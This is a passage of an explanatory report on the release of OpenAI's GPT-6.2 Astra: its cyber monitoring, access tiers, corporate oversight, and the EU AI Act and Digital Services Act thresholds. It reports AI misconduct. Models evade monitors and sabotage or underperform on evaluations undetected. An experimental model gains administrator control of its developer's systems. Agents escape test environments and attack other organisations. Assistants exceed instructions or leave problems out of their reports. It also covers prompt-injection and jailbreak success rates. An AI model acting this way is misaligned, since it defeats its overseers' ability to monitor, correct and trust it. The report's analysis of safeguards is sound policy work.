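OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. The monitor also makes the model more expensive to run. According to The Next Web (2026), it adds 20% to the computation, about as much as a fifth more active parameters would. OpenAI has nevertheless cut the price. A question with 10,000 tokens of retrieved text and a 300-token answer costs 9.2 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 11.5 cents with GPT-6 Astra.

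Resistance to prompt injection matters most for an assistant that reads company email. OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes tests in which an automated attacker hid instructions in material from third parties. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Successful attacks became 18 times rarer, but about one in 480 still worked, so a company still has to limit what the assistant may open and send.

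### One model, several levels of access

OpenAI varies how much help with cybersecurity people get from its models:

| Access | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid plans and API | Paying customers | Defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but not writing working attacks |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | General models without the usual cyber filters, for work such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software |
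| Daybreak Red | Customers approved for authorised attack testing | Specialised models such as GPT-6 Cyber |

Daybreak Blue removes filters around the model, as The Next Web explains, while the specialised models are trained differently. OpenAI made the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further to find and exploit flaws and to refuse fewer risky requests. It presumably made GPT-6 Cyber from a GPT-6 model in a similar way.

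OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it rated Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, with the rest to follow within weeks. CNA reports that OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. It also helped them develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI reported 304 critical findings to the Linux maintainers, with proposed repairs.

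The division became stricter with GPT-6.2 Astra. At launch, OpenAI planned to reduce the model's refusals only for a smaller group separately approved for Daybreak Red. Even these customers are still monitored and face some restrictions, which matters because someone could steal an approved customer's password.

The tighter limits restrict defenders who lack special access. OpenAI concedes that the limits block some legitimate research and that the GPT-6.2 models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A company's IT department could therefore find that the new model writes better reports but gives less help with protecting its network.

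### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

OpenAI had released a model in stages before it had a product to sell. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others or write spam. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

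In 2019 the public release stages differed in model size, with parameter count serving as a rough measure of danger. From May OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with selected partners working on AI and security, but everyone else got each version at the same time. In 2026 the stages differed in who had access and what the model would do for each user, because a customer who writes marketing plans and one who tests a bank's defences may need the same general ability but different permissions.

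GPT-2's release was irreversible because people could download the parameters. OpenAI hosts Astra itself, so it can make the model refuse more requests, close an account or withdraw the model. This makes a mistake easier to correct, but it doesn't undo an attack that has already happened.

The nine months between the release of the first and last versions of GPT-2 gave researchers time to study how well people and software could recognise generated text. Ordinary subscribers got GPT-6 Astra only days after the first group, which was hardly enough time for security specialists to find and repair many flaws. Delaying a release also helps less when others can build the same model. Two outside researchers published their own version of the full-sized GPT-2 in August 2019, three months before OpenAI released the original.

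### When the developer sells the office tool

OpenAI developed the model behind Bing Chat and Microsoft released it, and the companies' joint safety board failed to review a trial in advance. OpenAI both develops and releases ChatGPT, so it knows about every trial and can stop a release without asking a partner. But it also earns money from the product it is judging.

Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about a model's safety, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The government's role is weaker. Sam Altman told reporters that GPT-6 Astra had gone through a voluntary White House review and that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect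 high-severity security flaws*.

OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.2. It was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and its rival Anthropic was about to go public. Yet OpenAI had gone nearly two months without a new top model after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which is better evidence of restraint than any written procedure. But outsiders could not check whether GPT-6.1 was the only version that should have been withheld.

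OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow a company's templates and "read less like AI". Corporate customers can find the technical account of the model's weaknesses in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day. Such reports can change after a customer has relied on them. Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added to its report on that model that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings. Later that month, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions.

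OpenAI also planned to sell GPT-6 Astra through Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock cloud services, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Microsoft and Amazon both published safety rules for advanced models in February 2025. Amazon's rules apply to models it develops itself, so they don't require it to review Astra. Microsoft's rules also cover offensive cyber abilities, and the company runs its own checks on Copilot's answers.

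A reseller can refuse to offer a model, delay it or add its own filters. It can also test the model's output, but it would have to rely on OpenAI for evidence about the model's training and its behavior inside the laboratory. OpenAI says its monitoring covers its own external deployment, so customers who buy through a reseller should ask whether the same monitoring applies to the reseller's service and who receives the alerts.

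### Should ordinary users have a Critical model?

Office workers could benefit from a broad release. In OpenAI's own test of long professional projects, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra while using 22% fewer output tokens. Hardly any of these users need help attacking a browser, so refusing such requests rarely affects them. Withholding the model would not keep similar abilities off the market for long, since Epoch AI rates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 almost level with it in general capability, thezvi notes.

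Releasing the model can also show developers how it behaves on real work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged at the September launch that some uncertainty about a new model's behaviour remains once it is in use. Because OpenAI hosts the model, the company can respond to problems it discovers after release.

The case against release is that the safeguards are imperfect and some are getting weaker. In a test of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also have to get past the classifiers, and repeated attempts may draw attention to their accounts. But in early tests the GPT-6.2 models were easier to trick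 than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had to adjust the models' refusals before release.

Monitoring has a similar weakness, because it depends partly on what a model writes in its intermediate reasoning. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors in tests, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour at work. OpenAI says the evasion results come largely from tests that asked for evasion. However, Yeni Şafak reports that an experimental version of Astra gained administrator-level control over part of OpenAI's own systems during internal testing, and that staff did not notice immediately.

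Outside testers don't all agree with OpenAI's measurements. OpenAI's own biological tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, though the two sets of tests may measure different things. In cybersecurity, the firm Irregular found no clear improvement over GPT-6 Astra, and none of the models it tested could break into a fully protected target.

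Access levels are a reasonable answer to the cybersecurity risk, because OpenAI can deny dangerous help to people who don't need it and still sell them the model's other capabilities. But they don't protect office users from an assistant that exceeds its instructions or leaves a problem out of its report. Those faults can affect every office user, and in September OpenAI considered them serious enough to withhold a model. Because the assistant may leave out problems, the case for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra is weakest for long tasks that nobody checks until the end, which are also the tasks OpenAI most wants to sell it for.

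## The EU AI Act: oversight triggered by training compute

OpenAI wrote its own rules for releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and decided whether the model met them. In the European Union, developers also have legal duties under the AI Act. The strictest of these normally apply to any general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a little under half the compute estimated for GPT-4.

### What the threshold triggers

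The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which other companies build into many products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission considers that much compute typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large training dataset. By the rule that training compute is about six operations per parameter per token, that dataset would hold about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3, which took about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, would qualify.

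The provider of any such model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do. The technical documentation covers the model's architecture and training compute. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can request this documentation, so officials can obtain facts about GPT-5.5 that outsiders have to infer from its price, speed and knowledge of obscure towns.

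The Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and carries "systemic risk", meaning that it could do serious harm across the EU, for example to public health, security or fundamental rights. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished.

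A provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for its training compute. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when the Commission notifies the provider. If it disagrees, they apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The provider of a systemic-risk model must test it, including with deliberate attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Releasing a model as free and open-source exempts its provider from some of the ordinary documentation duties, but not from these.

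### Enforcement since 2 August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Three percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue is about $12 billion.

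The European Commission says it still prefers to start with informal technical talks with developers, but within a month it had also sent formal requests for information. The lawyer Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler's firm represents developers and saw the process at first hand.

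Some of these requests were about security, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires. But Virkkunen told journalists the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not know how many had affected Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents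 are doing. The Commission also wanted to know whether newer models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

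Any such case may depend on whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted it more broadly, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face. This position is awkward to defend because a developer has to assess the risk of an escape before it happens, but under the official's interpretation the duty to do so begins only afterwards.

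### Three models measured against the threshold

The threshold makes no mention of parameters, so models of very different sizes can reach it. At 20 training tokens per parameter, a compute-optimal dense model with N parameters takes 120N² FLOP to train. It reaches the threshold at

N = √(10²⁵ / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹¹,

or about 290 billion parameters. Two other designs give quite different results:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
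|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, dense | 290 billion | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 10²⁵ |
| Small and overtrained, dense | 30 billion | 30 billion | 56 trillion | 10²⁵ |
| Mixture of experts | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |

The 30-billion-parameter model would have to be trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter to reach the threshold, nearly nine times as many as Meta used for Llama 3 70B. Few developers would use that much data, so most dense models of this size will stay below the threshold. Training Llama 3 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below it.

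The mixture-of-experts model has the most parameters of the three but uses less than a third of the threshold compute. Its developer could train it on 52 trillion tokens before having to notify anyone. A company that announces a "trillion-parameter model" may therefore have no systemic-risk duties, while the maker of a dense model with 300 billion parameters probably has them.

### What training compute misses

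Some models below the threshold are more capable than some above it. Epoch AI estimates that training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is presumed to carry systemic risk. Alibaba's much smaller Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores higher on Epoch's capabilities index but almost certainly falls below the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach it, Alibaba would have had to train the model's 3 billion active parameters on about 560 trillion tokens, more than the estimated size of the whole indexed web.

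Distillation is one way to build such a model, and the Act covers it only in part. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) specify that the threshold applies to cumulative compute, and a recital of the Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data. If a model the size of GPT-4 generated all 15 trillion training tokens for the mixture-of-experts model in the table, this would take 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, at two operations per active parameter per token. Adding the 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for training would put the new model just over the threshold.

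If the large model writes only 1 trillion of the tokens, the total is 3.4 × 10²⁴, far below the threshold, even though the new model may learn the most from those tokens. The compute used to train the large model apparently doesn't count.

Inference compute doesn't count toward the threshold either, because it is used after training. Yet it probably explains much of GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over GPT-5.5. A customer can also make a model more capable by giving it more time and better tools. The provider's risk assessment can consider these gains, but only if the model has already crossed the threshold or the Commission has designated it.

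The best defence of the threshold is that officials need a test they can apply early, and a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will use before there is a model to test. A model also can't disguise its training compute, whereas GPT-6 Astra was able to deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. Crossing the threshold only starts the process, since providers can contest the classification. The Commission can also designate models the threshold misses, and the Act requires it to adjust the figure when technology changes.

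The compute threshold works well for the leading models. The rough estimate for Astra, 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 60 times the threshold, so errors in the estimate hardly matter. The threshold works less well for small, capable models that fall below it, because the Commission has to notice them before it can designate them.

Officials also depend on developers to report their compute honestly. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these reports. Outsiders can't easily check them. When Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of models for which it knew the true figure, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error that size, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could appear to have used 1.8 × 10²⁵.

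### How many models will cross it

Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were below that threshold but could not rule out. The list ends in mid-2025, so the number today must be higher. Only nine of the 33 estimates are labelled high-precision.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how fast the number will grow. It assumes that the compute used for AI grows about fourfold a year, and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models for release. It divides this compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% went into models at least a tenth the size of the largest.

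| Models covered | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These counts cover models worldwide, and not all of them will fall under the Act. Some developers won't offer their models in Europe, and image and video generators may not count as general-purpose. But Kumar and Manning did not count modified versions, and the database they used covers only notable models.

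In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about 135 models would cross 10²⁵ FLOP in under four years, or three a month. If testing each one took five people three months, the AI Office would need about 46 people for this work alone. It would need more towards the end of that period, since they expect each year to add more models than the last.

The number of companies should grow more slowly. By my count of Epoch AI's list, twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The AI Office can examine a company's security and incident reporting once for several models, but it still has to test each model separately.

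Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP would roughly halve the median count for 2028. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the workload steadier. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028 if the threshold covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest. But a model doesn't become safer because a competitor trains a bigger one. Developers would also find it hard to plan around a threshold that depends on a competitor's secret compute.

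California and New York already use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the leaked figures are right, GPT-4 is above the European threshold and below this one. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, reserves its strictest duties for developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has the same two thresholds. The revenue test exempts small companies from these duties, but also a well-funded start-up that trains a very large model before it has many customers. The EU has no such test, so that start-up would have the same duties there as Google.

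### From the model to the office suite

When Microsoft builds an OpenAI model into Word, OpenAI keeps the duties for the model and Microsoft takes on those for the finished system. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes this division of duties. OpenAI must give Microsoft up-to-date documentation on the model's intended tasks, technical specifications and training data. Microsoft needs this documentation for every model that Copilot can select.

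Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that chatbots identify themselves to users as automated and that AI-generated content carries marks that software can detect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Similar office products can have different supervisors. The AI Office oversees a system if the same company or group makes both the system and its model, as Mondaq explains, and national authorities oversee most others. The AI Office therefore oversees ChatGPT Work and Gemini in Google Workspace. National authorities oversee Copilot when it runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, but on a literal reading of the rule, the AI Office oversees it when it runs on Microsoft's own. Copilot's automatic mode can switch between these models from one request to the next, so the AI Office and national authorities will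 have to agree on who is in charge.

A vendor that trains a model further may become the provider of a new model. Under the guidelines, this depends on whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original training compute is an indication that it does. The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), so OpenAI can't make its own model legally new by training it further.

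If the leaked figures are right, a third of GPT-4's training compute would be about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, enough to train it on another 4.3 trillion tokens. A law firm's software supplier that fine-tunes such a model on 100 million tokens of contracts uses about a forty-thousandth of that compute.

If the vendor can't know or estimate the original compute, the limit for a systemic-risk model is instead a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. For a model trained with as much compute as Astra, a vendor that knew the original compute could therefore use 60 times as much compute before becoming a provider as one that didn't.

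A vendor that crosses the threshold must document only its own changes and new training data. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the vendor must also meet all systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Compute is a worse guide to risk for modified models than for new ones. A developer can train a model to refuse fewer dangerous requests, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Cyber, possibly using only a tiny fraction of the original compute. The one-third figure is only an indication, so the Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant.

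An employer that uses Copilot to summarise meetings has few duties under the Act. If it uses AI for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list, such as choosing among job applicants, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and inform the staff affected. An employer that uses a general assistant for such a purpose may also become the provider of a high-risk system.

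The EU has postponed these high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From December 2027, some users, including public bodies, must also assess how a high-risk system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form for this assessment until 15 January 2027. Until the rules apply, a ministry that ranks applicants with an AI assistant must comply with data protection and employment law, but not with the Act's high-risk duties.

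### ChatGPT as a search engine

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines, uses a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million such users for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and announced the decision in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

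By January 2027 OpenAI must assess and reduce the service's risks, including those to minors, elections and users' mental health. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* adds that OpenAI will need yearly independent audits and must give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, twice the maximum for model providers under the AI Act.

It is less clear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer with or without searching the web. OpenAI's user figure covers only search, but the designation names ChatGPT as a whole. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions only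 over the coming months.

A threshold based on user numbers can cover products that a compute threshold misses. The Commission designated Google Search under the Digital Services Act in 2023, so Google has to assess the risks of AI Overviews even if the small, fast models that probably generate most of them took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
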